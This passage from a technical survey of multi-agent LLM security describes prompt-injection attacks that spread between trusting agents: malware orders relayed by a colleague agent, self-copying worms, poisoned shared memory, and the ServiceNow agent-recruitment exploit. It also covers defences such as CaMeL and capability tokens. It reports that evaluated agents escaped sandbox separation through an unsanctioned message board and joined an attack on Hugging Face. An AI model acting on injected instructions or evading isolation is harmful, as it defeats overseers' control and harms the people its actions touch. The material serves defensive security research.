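A hub agent thus usually compares other agents' work, which can limit their errors, and gives them instructions, which can spread its own. But the hub need not be the strongest model. On web research tasks, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three model families. A weak model at the hub seems to be less dangerous than a specific false claim there, though no experiment here compares the two directly.

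The hierarchy's benefit may also come more from checking than from its shape. Huang and colleagues added two safeguards to a linear system of an analyst, a coder and a tester. They told every agent that it could challenge the work it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. A faulty coder had cut the system's success rate on coding tasks from 76.2% to 43.3%. With both safeguards, the rate rose to 75.0%, although the agents were still arranged in a chain.

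### Faulty links and faulty agents

Extra links between agents protect against some faults and make others worse. *MESA* (2026) corrupted single links in teams with different layouts. In a customer service task, the corruption had its intended effect about 35% of the time in a chain and about 10% in a mesh. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues made one agent give a wrong answer, and the most densely connected team did worst.

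The two results are compatible. In a mesh, a corrupted link misleads one receiver, which can check the message against several other sources, whereas a mistaken agent sends the same mistake to everyone, and each agent that believes it becomes another apparent source.

Shen and colleagues had six GPT-3.5 agents answer multiple-choice questions. They started with a fully connected team, removed links at random until only a chain was left, and measured how often one wrong agent turned a correct final answer into a wrong one. This measure was up to 19% lower in the chain. Because it was weighted to count agents with many links less, the raw difference was probably larger. But extra links also helped correct answers spread. When the researchers gave one agent the right answer to a question the team had got wrong, that agent's influence was 10.5% greater in the fully connected team than in the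 chain. Accuracy was highest with an intermediate number of links.

This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that a faulty agent did the most damage in linear systems. The difference in tasks probably explains the conflict. In the multiple-choice experiment, every agent could answer the question on its own, so a chain contained six attempts at the same problem. In MetaGPT, only the engineer writes the code, and the later agents have no other version to fall back on. Having few links between agents limits the damage only if the later agents can do without the faulty one.

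Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, isolated the effect of the number of links in a team of six agents running the model Grok 4.3. They planted a false report with one agent and counted how many of its direct neighbours accepted it. The average was 0.67 with two neighbours, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five, which is exactly one third each time. The share was constant because each agent had private information with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, the false report had a stated reliability of 80%, and the model always followed the higher number. Two of the six reliability levels were below 80%, which matches the one-third share. The test therefore shows that more agents believe a false report when it reaches more of them, if each is equally likely to believe it. It does not show how likely a real agent is to believe a false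 claim.

The claim spread further when each agent had four neighbours instead of two, but a fifth neighbour made no difference. In 12 cases that the researchers followed to the end, the claim reached 20% of the other agents with two neighbours each, and 33% with either four or five. With four, every agent that was going to accept the claim had already heard it.

Niu and colleagues also worked out when a network can have enough links to be accurate and few enough to contain errors. Let *k* be the number of neighbours of each agent, τ the exposure that one misled agent causes over each link before it is corrected, and *q* the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim. One misled agent then misleads about

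*R* = *q*τ*k*

others, and the claim tends to spread if *R* is above 1. Accuracy sets a minimum for *k*. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time, independently of the rest, and takes the majority view among itself and its neighbours. To be right 90% of the time it needs 16 neighbours. With τ = 0.12 and *q* = 1/3, that gives *R* = 0.64, and the error dies out. If *q* is 2/3, *R* is 1.28, and no network meets both requirements. Such a team would have to make its agents harder to convince, or correct them sooner, because rearranging the links cannot solve the problem.

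All this assumes that an extra link adds to an agent's influence. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of influence among its neighbours, *R* does not depend on the number of links. An orchestrator that writes a claim into a file that every agent reads in full is closer to the first case, and an agent that can send only a few short messages is closer to the second. Studies that compare layouts seldom report which case applies.

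Attempts to rank layouts by a single number have had mixed results. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compared a chain, a star and a mesh of small Qwen2.5 models on a 12-step task. Ranking the layouts by one property of the network gave the correct order for robustness to disturbances. Ranking them by another, the spectral radius of a related matrix, gave the reverse of the correct order for accumulated error. Neither result is strong evidence, because with only three layouts any given order has a one-in-six chance of coming up at random.

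### Better layout or better model?

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the layout of the agents mattered far more than the model. They compared 1,408 faulted cases run with every combination of three models and three layouts. Switching to the flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching the model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%, and the two changes rescued almost entirely different cases. The model mattered less partly because of the kind of fault, since even an excellent model cannot use evidence that never arrives. The researchers also did not test the strongest models available.

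Once the message reaches an agent that has to judge it, the choice of model can matter more than the arrangement. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured the rate of harmful behaviour by models in different layouts. With Qwen3-VL, the rate was by far the highest in the star layout, at 37%. The rate for GPT-5.4 was at most 3% in every layout, which leaves little harmful behaviour for a better arrangement to prevent.

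## How do attacks travel between agents that trust each other?

In the insurance example, injected text in an upload could trigger a payment even though the attacker had no direct access to the payment agent. Several weaknesses make this possible. Unless a system's design separates instructions from data, a language model receives both as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The receiving agent also cannot see how the sending agent arrived at a request. *PCM* (2026), which proposes messages that carry proof of what happened, gives the example of a customer-service agent that asks a payments agent to issue a refund. The request can look the same whether the company owes the money, injected text has misled the customer-service agent, or another program is impersonating that agent. The receiving agent also often has authority that the sender lacks, which is usually why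 the sender made the request.

### Orders from a colleague

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make 18 models install malware. The order worked on 17 models when a user gave it directly to an agent that could run commands on a computer, and on 15 when the agent came across it in a document it had retrieved. It worked on all 18 when an agent that could not run commands read the document and passed the order to a second agent that could. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 refused the order in the document but carried it out when it came from another agent.

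The 100% is the share of models that fell for at least one attempt, after the researchers tried six versions of the attack up to three times each. This low threshold matters less than it might seem for the result on colleagues' requests, because one of the six versions worked on all 18 models. A bigger problem is that the second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions. The first agent also removed signs of an attack by passing on the command without the pushy language that had surrounded it in the document. The three models that changed their behaviour may have trusted a colleague, or they may simply have seen fewer warning signs.

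Lupinacci and colleagues then gave three of the models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) a tool meant only for checking whether a network address responds. The direct order and the document still worked, but the colleague's request failed on all three, because the second agent picked out the address and ignored the rest. When the researchers switched to a tool that could also start other programs, the request worked on all three again, so the second agent's capabilities mattered more here than its model.

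In a different experiment, attacks succeeded less often through messages between agents than through documents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts each, on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. An attack counted as successful if an agent did something outside its role. Text in documents and other tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts, and text in messages between agents in 31%. Attacks on the way the orchestrator directs and combines work succeeded in 28%, and direct input from a user in 19%.

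These rates are shares of attempts, so they can't be compared with a count of models that failed at least once. The agents also had specific jobs, such as checking compliance, whereas the second agent in the malware test was set up to follow orders. Paul and Nandy tested three models from 2024 and reported the highest rate for each attack, so a typical model of that generation would probably have failed less often.

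### False claims that sound official

An attacker can sometimes succeed without giving an order, because agents that accept a false claim may carry it into the final product through their normal work. As described earlier, Xie and colleagues found that a plainly stated false claim seldom got that far. When they presented such claims as company policy or as confirmed by an administrator, the claims reached the final product in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. With LangChain on general-knowledge questions, for example, the rate rose from 3.3% to 95%. Presenting the claim as the fix for an urgent security problem worked in 77% to 100% of runs in the same five frameworks.

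CrewAI was the exception, with rates between 32% and 52% for both disguises. The layout cannot explain the difference, because LangGraph also arranges its agents in a star and its rates were between 98% and 100%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each framework coordinates its agents and routes their messages.

The official tone was no evidence that the claim was true or that anyone had approved it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) distinguishes several cues that an agent might mistake for approval, including authoritative language, a named source, out-of-date credentials and correctly formatted metadata. None of these authorises an action, and even valid proof of authorisation would not show that the claim is true.

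### Too much trust without an attacker

Agents can also reveal too much information when nobody is attacking them. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving one agent sensitive information, such as salaries or access codes, and having a second agent ask it for help with a task. The task might need only the total payroll, for instance, and not individual employees' names and salaries. The study set the first agent's trust in the second to low, medium or high, and ran 1,488 conversations across 19 invented scenarios. The table gives the results for one framework, as the share of conversations in which the first agent revealed more than the task required.

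| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Xu and colleagues use the term "trust-vulnerability paradox" because the trust that helps agents work together also makes them reveal more than they should. But the experiment's design produced part of the increase, since the trust setting directly controlled how strictly the first agent screened its information and how much detail it gave. The differences between models are more informative, since the same change in the setting raised disclosure by 36 percentage points for GPT and 66 for Llama.

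Evidence for the other half of the paradox, that trust makes the agents more successful, is weaker. The task success rates reported for Llama are 5%, 22% and 71%, the same as its disclosure rates, which suggests that the two measures were mixed up in the paper.

Requests that seemed legitimate were more effective than obvious attacks. Agents revealed too much in 41% of conversations with urgent or out-of-scope requests, compared with 20% of those where someone openly impersonated another party. Splitting the sensitive information among several agents reduced Llama's disclosure rate at high trust from 71% to 38%, but raised it at low trust from 5% to 15%. Adding an agent to supervise disclosures reduced the high-trust rate to 36% and raised the low-trust rate less, to 9%.

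A later proposal, *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), gives each agent separate scores for qualities such as reliability and cooperativeness. An agent can lose access if one score is very low, even if the others are high, so an attacker who behaves well for a while can't earn dangerous permissions through cooperation alone. The evidence consists of proofs and a simulation, which both assume that the system has informative checks for each quality.

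### Text that copies itself

Some injected text makes an agent pass it on to other agents, much as a computer worm spreads between machines. In 2024, Morris II showed that self-copying prompts could spread through applications built on language models, and Prompt Infection showed that they could pass directly from one model to another, as *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) recounts. The 2026 paper adds that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems. Conventional security focuses on who may change a file, but just reading a file may change an agent's behaviour.

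The early demonstrations used simplified systems, but in *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations, on an isolated network. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the attack text in its permanent configuration, ran the harmful command after a restart and repeated the text in later messages. Attacks succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. The success rate was 82% when the text arrived in an add-on package, compared with 55% for a direct message and 51% for a web page.

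Agents that refused the harmful command sometimes still spread the attack. With Kimi-K2.5, the text ended up in the configuration in 65% of trials. The agent ran the command in 48% of trials and passed the text on in 55%, so it sometimes passed the text on without running the command. In a separate test, no agent removed the text on its own over five restarts.

Zhang and colleagues also followed chains of up to five further agents. Attacks travelled 4.8 steps on average through add-on packages and 3.0 through direct messages. Each agent reworded the direct messages, and the instructions became vaguer and less authoritative along the way. The other routes passed on a fixed web page or file, so the instructions stayed the same.

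From these results, the researchers projected that an outbreak among 40,000 agents would level off with about 95% of them infected, even with Kimi-K2.5, if owners cleaned up 5% of infected agents in each cycle. The projection assumes that every agent meets five others per cycle and that each meeting spreads the infection as effectively as in the experiment, where the attacker had up to three attempts of eight turns each. Real contacts may be much rarer and shorter. OpenClaw's sandbox, which closes the agent off from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the necessary controls switched on.

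### Poisoned memory

Agents that share a memory can pass on an attack without exchanging messages. One agent stores the attacker's text as a fact or a working rule, and another reads it later, perhaps during an unrelated task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, describes an attack called MINJA that used only ordinary queries to plant false entries in an agent's memory, with a 98.2% success rate. An agent must still retrieve a planted entry and act on it before the attack takes effect.

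A model can resist planted instructions and still leave them for other agents to read. In tests with poisoned memory files, *Bad Memory* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a planted rule favouring a brand and refused to follow it. But it left the user to decide whether to delete the rule, so the rule remained for later sessions. GPT-5.2 never carried out a planted instruction to use a tool without permission, but it did not recognise the text as malicious and moved it to another file. If several agents share those files, the team's safety depends on whether the next agent to read them also resists the instructions.

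### A weak agent that recruits a strong one

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. Its assistant, Now Assist, lets agents find one another and share tasks. In 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a security company, showed how a user who could create tickets but not read other people's could exploit this. As that user, Costello created a ticket containing injected instructions. He then, as an administrator, asked an agent to categorise it. That agent recruited a second agent that could read and change records, and the second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket. The attack worked even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on.

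Now Assist's agents normally work with the permissions of the person who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the text they are reading. The agents could therefore use the administrator's authority to follow instructions from someone who had almost none. This is the confused deputy problem from the insurance example, except that here the first agent looked for another agent that could carry out the instructions. The default settings made this easy by placing agents in the same team and making them visible to one another. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker administrator rights and to email out confidential data.

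According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The reply has some basis, since the attack works only if the powerful tools run without human approval, and customers can require approval or put agents in separate teams. But it leaves customers responsible for changing defaults that many may not know about. Costello demonstrated the attack but did not report one against a customer, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents.

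### Do newer models resist these attacks?

Some newer models resist injected text much better than others. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that attacks in legal tasks succeeded 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 58.1% against GPT-5.4 and 66.2% against GPT-5.2, with each model running in its developer's own agent software. The figure for GPT-5.4 is far above the 3% maximum for harmful behaviour in the comparison of layouts described earlier. The model may have complied because sending an email to the wrong person or adding a sentence to a legal filing looks like ordinary office work. In *AgentAudit* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 scored above 90 out of 100 on a test with injected emails, while GPT-5 scored 30.

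Even a low success rate helps an attacker who can keep trying. In a public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, or roughly 60 times in about 12,000 attempts.

Most of these tests hide the attack in outside material rather than in a message from a fellow agent. The closest newer evidence comes from *LivePI* (2026), which tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex. Injected emails succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. Injected group chat messages worked on all five, because the agents treated chat messages as a normal source of instructions, as they would a request from a fellow agent.

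A model's resistance to forged documents is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to other agents' false claims. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) compares how often a model makes a harmful change because of a forged document with how often it does so on another agent's unsupported word. Nobody appears to have repeated the malware experiment, or the tests with official-sounding claims, on the leading models of late 2026. The *AgentWorm* trials included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The ServiceNow weakness depends less on the model. A more resistant model would make the first step harder, but an attacker whose text got through could still use the administrator's authority.

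## Where should the trust boundaries sit?

A more resistant model lets fewer attacks through, but a designer still has to decide where the system should catch the rest. A good rule is to put a boundary wherever the source of information changes or the authority to act on it increases, and to enforce that boundary outside the model. In the claims system, these places include the two identified earlier, between the uploads and the reading agent and in front of the payment agent. Two helpers that read the same database with the same login need no boundary between them, because an attacker who hijacks one gains nothing by reaching the other.

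Enforcing a boundary outside the model means using ordinary code that runs regardless of what the model writes. If the model does the checking itself, the text it is checking can influence the result.

### Where the rule comes from

The part about authority goes back to the shared computers of the 1970s, for which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One is least privilege, which means that every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and helps designers decide where to install what the paper calls "firewalls". Another is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. A few lines of code in front of the bank interface can meet this standard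 because every transfer has to pass through them, but a prompt telling the payment agent to pay only approved claims does not, since the agent may ignore it.

Checking every access does not help if the system checks the wrong party's permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler could write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing file. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. The operating system had checked that the compiler could write there, but not whether the user could. According to Hardy, this happened because the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. The Now Assist agents had the same problem when they used an administrator's authority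 to follow a ticket writer's instructions.

Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no capability for the billing file would have none to give. (Tokens that carry authority from one agent to another, covered in the next section, build on this idea.)

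The part of the rule about sources comes from information-flow control. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, assigns each piece of data to a class and specifies which classes may flow into which others. A value computed from inputs of classes A₁, …, Aₙ belongs to their combined class, and a program may store it in a place of class B only if

A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B,

where ⊕ combines classes and the arrow means "may flow into". Denning was concerned with secrecy, but the same bookkeeping works for trust. Suppose the claims system has two classes, "insurer" and "claimant", and anything computed partly from claimant data counts as claimant data. The $83,000 payment is then claimant data, even though the deductible came from the insurer and the insurer's own agent did the subtraction. An agent that summarises or recalculates something does not become its source, so the system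 has to keep track of where the data originally came from.

### The boundaries in the claims system

Applied to the insurance example, the rule gives five boundaries:

| Boundary | Check | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between uploads and the reading agent | The agent can only fill in fixed fields of the claim record | Text in an upload that directly triggers an action | False values, such as $84,000, and any instructions in free-text fields |
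| Between agents | Code separates instructions from data and keeps a record of each value's origin | Text from an upload that reaches another agent as an order | False values, including ones that affect a choice between permitted steps |
| Between an agent and its tools | Code checks the agent's permissions and the origin of the values it sends | Calls outside the agent's job, or a transfer to an account named in an upload | Harmful use of a permitted call |
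| Around shared memory | Each entry keeps its origin, and agents cannot treat it as an instruction | A planted entry that gives orders during a later claim | False entries that agents use as facts |
| Before a payment | A second, independent approval | A transfer that one deceived agent orders | An error that misleads both approvers |

An instruction can get past the reading agent in the description of the damage, which the next agent may read, but not in the amount field if code accepts only a number there. Of the five boundaries, only the second approval could catch the misread zero, and only if the approver looks at the scan.

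Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, supports that second approval. They compare the principle to a bank's safe-deposit box with two keys. If different people hold the keys, deceiving one of them is not enough to open the box. In the claims system, a payment could require approval from both the decision agent and a staff member who has checked the amount against the roofer's quote. If the staff member looked only at the claim record, both approvals would depend on the same misreading.

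Human approval also becomes less reliable the more often people have to give it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that many users cannot judge the technical commands an agent is about to run. An insurer would do better to require staff approval for large transfers than for every step.

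Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism applies to shared memory. Anything that many users share can carry information between them, so designers should keep sharing to a minimum. If all claims use the same memory, one claimant's upload can affect every later claim. Giving each claim its own memory prevents this, but the agents then lose anything useful they learned from earlier claims, such as the signs of a common fraud.

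Separation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents in separate sandboxes for a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 of the agents communicated anyway through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Designers therefore need to test whether agents can get around a boundary when they try.

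### Planning before reading untrusted data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that apply this restriction and leave agents with different amounts of freedom.

An action selector turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives their results, so outside data cannot influence it. A plan-then-execute agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of an email the agent already planned to send, but it cannot make the agent send another. In the map-reduce design, a separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as whether it is an invoice. A malicious document can distort only the answer about itself. Context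 minimisation removes the user's request before the model writes its reply, so instructions hidden in the request cannot shape the reply.

A fixed plan can still be dangerous if its steps are too powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that is only allowed to find and move files. Injected text could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

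In the dual-LLM design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output only by variable name, as in "send the text in variable 1 to this address", and ordinary software fills in the contents.

The sixth design, code-then-execute, turns the plan into a program. Its best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For an insurance claim, CaMeL's privileged model might write something like this:

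```
record = quarantined("Extract the event and the amount", upload)
cover  = check_policy(policy_number, record.event)
if cover.valid:
    pay(account_on_file, record.amount - cover.deductible)
```

The privileged model writes this program from the insurer's request and the tool descriptions, without seeing the upload. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs it and calls the tools. If the roofer's quote contains hidden text about another bank account, that text can put false values into `record`, but it cannot add a second payment to the program.

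The interpreter also labels every value with its sources and with who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, a short function called a policy checks the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The insurer could write a policy that denies any transfer to an account number taken from an upload. But it could not deny every transfer whose amount comes from an upload, because the repair cost comes from one.

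Data can also influence a value without being copied into it. Suppose the program sets `suspicious` to false and changes it to true only if the quarantined model finds signs of tampering. If text in the upload misleads that model into answering no, `suspicious` stays false, so the upload has determined its value. Denning calls this an implicit flow, and her model applies the condition's label to every variable that the conditional code could change, whether or not that code runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL misses such flows when the program skips the conditional code, so it may treat `suspicious` as trusted.

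### When each agent is secure but the team is not

CaMeL protects a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave it to each of three agents running GPT-5.2 and still hijacked the team. The user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The orchestrator got the data from a database agent, summarised it and told a notification agent to send it. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address.

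The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original plans, but the orchestrator put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treats the whole message as a trusted user request, so it added an email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another.

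They also prove that the problem arises in any hierarchy of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data and agents can use a tool's result when they write instructions. If the agent with that tool has another agent below it, it can put the data into an instruction to that agent. Otherwise, the agent has a parent, which can ask it for the data and then call it again with an instruction that contains the data. In both cases, untrusted data can change an agent's plan.

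The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of named values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool. The receiving agent's privileged model receives the instruction but not the contents of the values, which keep their labels. For example, an orchestrator could tell the payment agent to pay the amount in `loss` to the account in `account`, and nothing in the upload could alter that instruction.

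Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on MultiAgentDojo, their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a benchmark with attacks hidden in office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The table gives the average results for five models and the loss of usefulness on a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks.

| Protection | Successful attacks | Drop in task success, all five models | Drop in task success, two strongest models |
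|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points | 14.3 points |

Most of the penalty comes from using CaMeL at all, and protecting the messages between agents adds little to it. The extra benefit was also small in this test. The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is about nine attacks out of 4,745, although every successful attack used boundary laundering. The benchmark's standard attacks are weak evidence of how often an attacker who deliberately targeted this weakness would succeed.

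The average attack success rate of 12.9% without protection also comes mainly from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). The attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On these figures, protection lowered the strongest models' task success by about 14 points and prevented very few attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, because attackers succeeded against every leading model tested in the public competition described earlier. For a payment system, the guarantee may be worth the lost task success even if successful attacks are rare.

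The guarantee covers only the sequence of actions, and the experiments used no policies to control the data in those actions. It also applies only to hierarchies in which each agent has one parent, which leaves open how to protect agents that message one another freely or share a memory. Multi-CaMeL also uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it can miss the same implicit flows.

The separation can also let ordinary errors through. In several runs on the maintenance tasks, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The parent agent had written its program before this reply arrived, and the program carried on with the wrong data. In the claims system, the coverage agent might return last year's policy, and the payment would be based on it.

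### What strict boundaries cost

Most of CaMeL's and multi-CaMeL's failures happened because the agents had committed to a plan before seeing any data. In some tasks, the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. Planning in advance is a bigger problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote a complete program in advance, with branches for the different things that might appear. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks.

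The protected agents kept up to 57% of their performance. That figure comes from runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, where they solved 62 of the 109 tasks that the unprotected agent had solved, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt they solved 31, or 28%. They used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the unprotected agent. An alternative called FIDES, which plans one step at a time while hiding tool outputs from the planner, did about as well over five attempts but used 29.6 times as many.

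Attackers could also influence which of the prepared branches the agent took. Many of the programs included a step to close any cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as such a notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking a second model, did not reliably prevent it. The insurance program above has a similar weakness, because false text in an upload could make ordinary wear look like storm damage and send the program down the branch that pays.

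Some tasks also require an agent to follow instructions from outside sources, such as a website that tells it to enter a code sent by email. The benchmark *AgentDyn* (2026) includes helpful instructions of this kind, and nearly all the defences that had done well on older benchmarks struggled on it. CaMeL completed none of the tasks, so it means little that no attack succeeded against it. *AutoDojo* (2026) did not test CaMeL on these tasks because CaMeL would need extensive policies for each set. CaMeL's failure to complete any *AgentDyn* tasks may therefore partly reflect how much policy writing the testers did.

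Zhang and Lu (2026) argue in *ATrust* that the trust boundary should expand as the agent works. ATrust starts by trusting only the user's request. Each time a tool returns text, a small model splits it into pieces and labels each piece as related or unrelated to the task, based on the information already trusted. ATrust condenses the related pieces and adds them to the trusted information, which the agent uses to plan its next step. For example, if the task is to book a table on a website, ATrust can add the site's booking instructions and leave out an unrelated instruction to send data elsewhere.

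These are some of Zhang and Lu's results with GPT-4o, an older model, on tasks that contained attacks:

| Protection | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 46.7% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 33.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AuthGraph | 58.0% | 1.0% | 47.0% | 2.0% |
| ATrust | 66.8% | 1.2% | 61.1% | 4.4% |

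Of the protections in the table, ATrust let agents complete the most tasks on both benchmarks, and it increased token use by only 9% to 16%. Agents completed more tasks on AgentDojo (72.3%) when the user's request was repeated after the untrusted text, but 35.8% of attacks succeeded. AuthGraph, which Zhang and Lu class as a defence with a largely fixed boundary, blocked slightly more attacks and kept most of the agent's usefulness. The losses with CaMeL therefore come at least partly from its particular design.

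Another of their tests suggests that expanding the boundary mainly improves security. Using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, Zhang and Lu kept the same labelling model but had it compare everything with the original request alone. Task completion under attack fell only from 46.2% to 42.6%, but successful attacks rose from 3.6% to 14.0%. The labelling model apparently identifies irrelevant instructions better when its input shows how far the task has progressed.

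ATrust does not meet the rule's requirement to enforce boundaries outside the model, because a model decides what to trust. When Zhang and Lu added a sentence saying the information came from trusted and useful sources, the attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 12.1%. That is still far below the 50.2% without protection, but the increase shows that an attacker can influence the model's decision.

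Relevance is also a poor test of authority. A line in the roofer's quote giving new bank details is relevant to paying the claim, so ATrust might well admit it. The insurer could use a system like ATrust to choose what its agents read and still have code in front of the bank interface reject any account number that came from an upload. That check would not withhold anything the agents need to assess the damage.

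## How can an agent delegate work without handing over too much authority?

Code in front of the bank interface can reject a transfer only if it can check what the calling agent is allowed to do. Many systems never specify this. The first agent gets a login or access token that gives access to every tool the job might need, and each agent passes it on unchanged. Engineers call such a login or token a bearer credential because whoever holds it can use it.

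In the claims system, the estimating agent only needs to read the record and subtract the deductible, but a shared bearer credential lets it do everything the payment agent can. If an instruction hidden in the damage description hijacks the estimating agent, the agent can approve the claim, send money to the attacker's account and open other customers' policies. It can also send the credential to the attacker, who can keep using it from another computer after the agents have finished.

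Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a simple system that worked this way and assumed that an attacker fully controlled a model's output. All four attacks they tried succeeded: misusing an agent's legitimate authority, replaying a stolen token, making an agent use permissions its task did not require, and taking over a sub-agent. They also examined four widely used frameworks and found that three of them, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no built-in way to confine a hijacked agent. The fourth, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, ties each token to one server and lets tokens expire quickly, but it does not narrow authority when one agent delegates to another.

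Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent to reach these findings, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the specification of MCP. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen don't claim to control access, so developers have to add access control themselves. Not all developers do. The paper cites a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication.

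### Authority that shrinks at each handoff

Attenuation is the rule that authority can only shrink when an agent passes it on. Dantuluri and Sundi enforce it with a broker, an ordinary program between the agents and their tools that issues and checks tokens.

In the claims system, the chain would start with a person. At 09:00 a claims handler authorises the orchestrator to settle claim 5127 and to make one payment of up to $10,000. Each time the orchestrator hands over a task, the broker issues a new token with less authority:

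| Holder | Permitted actions on claim 5127 | Payment limit | Expires | Further handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | All steps needed to settle the claim | One transfer of up to $10,000 to the account on file | 17:00 | 2 |
| Reading agent | Open the uploads, write to the record | None | 09:05 | 0 |
| Coverage agent | Look up the claimant's policy | None | 09:10 | 0 |
| Estimating agent | Read the record, run calculations | None | 09:15 | 1 |
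| Helper that looks up repair prices | Read the list of repairs | None | 09:12 | 0 |
| Decision agent | Change the claim's status | None | 09:20 | 0 |
| Payment agent | Order a transfer | One transfer of up to $7,400 to the account on file | 09:21 | 0 |

A hijacked estimating agent can now read one claim record for a few minutes and return a false estimate. If it requests a payment token, the broker refuses because the agent's own token does not include payments.

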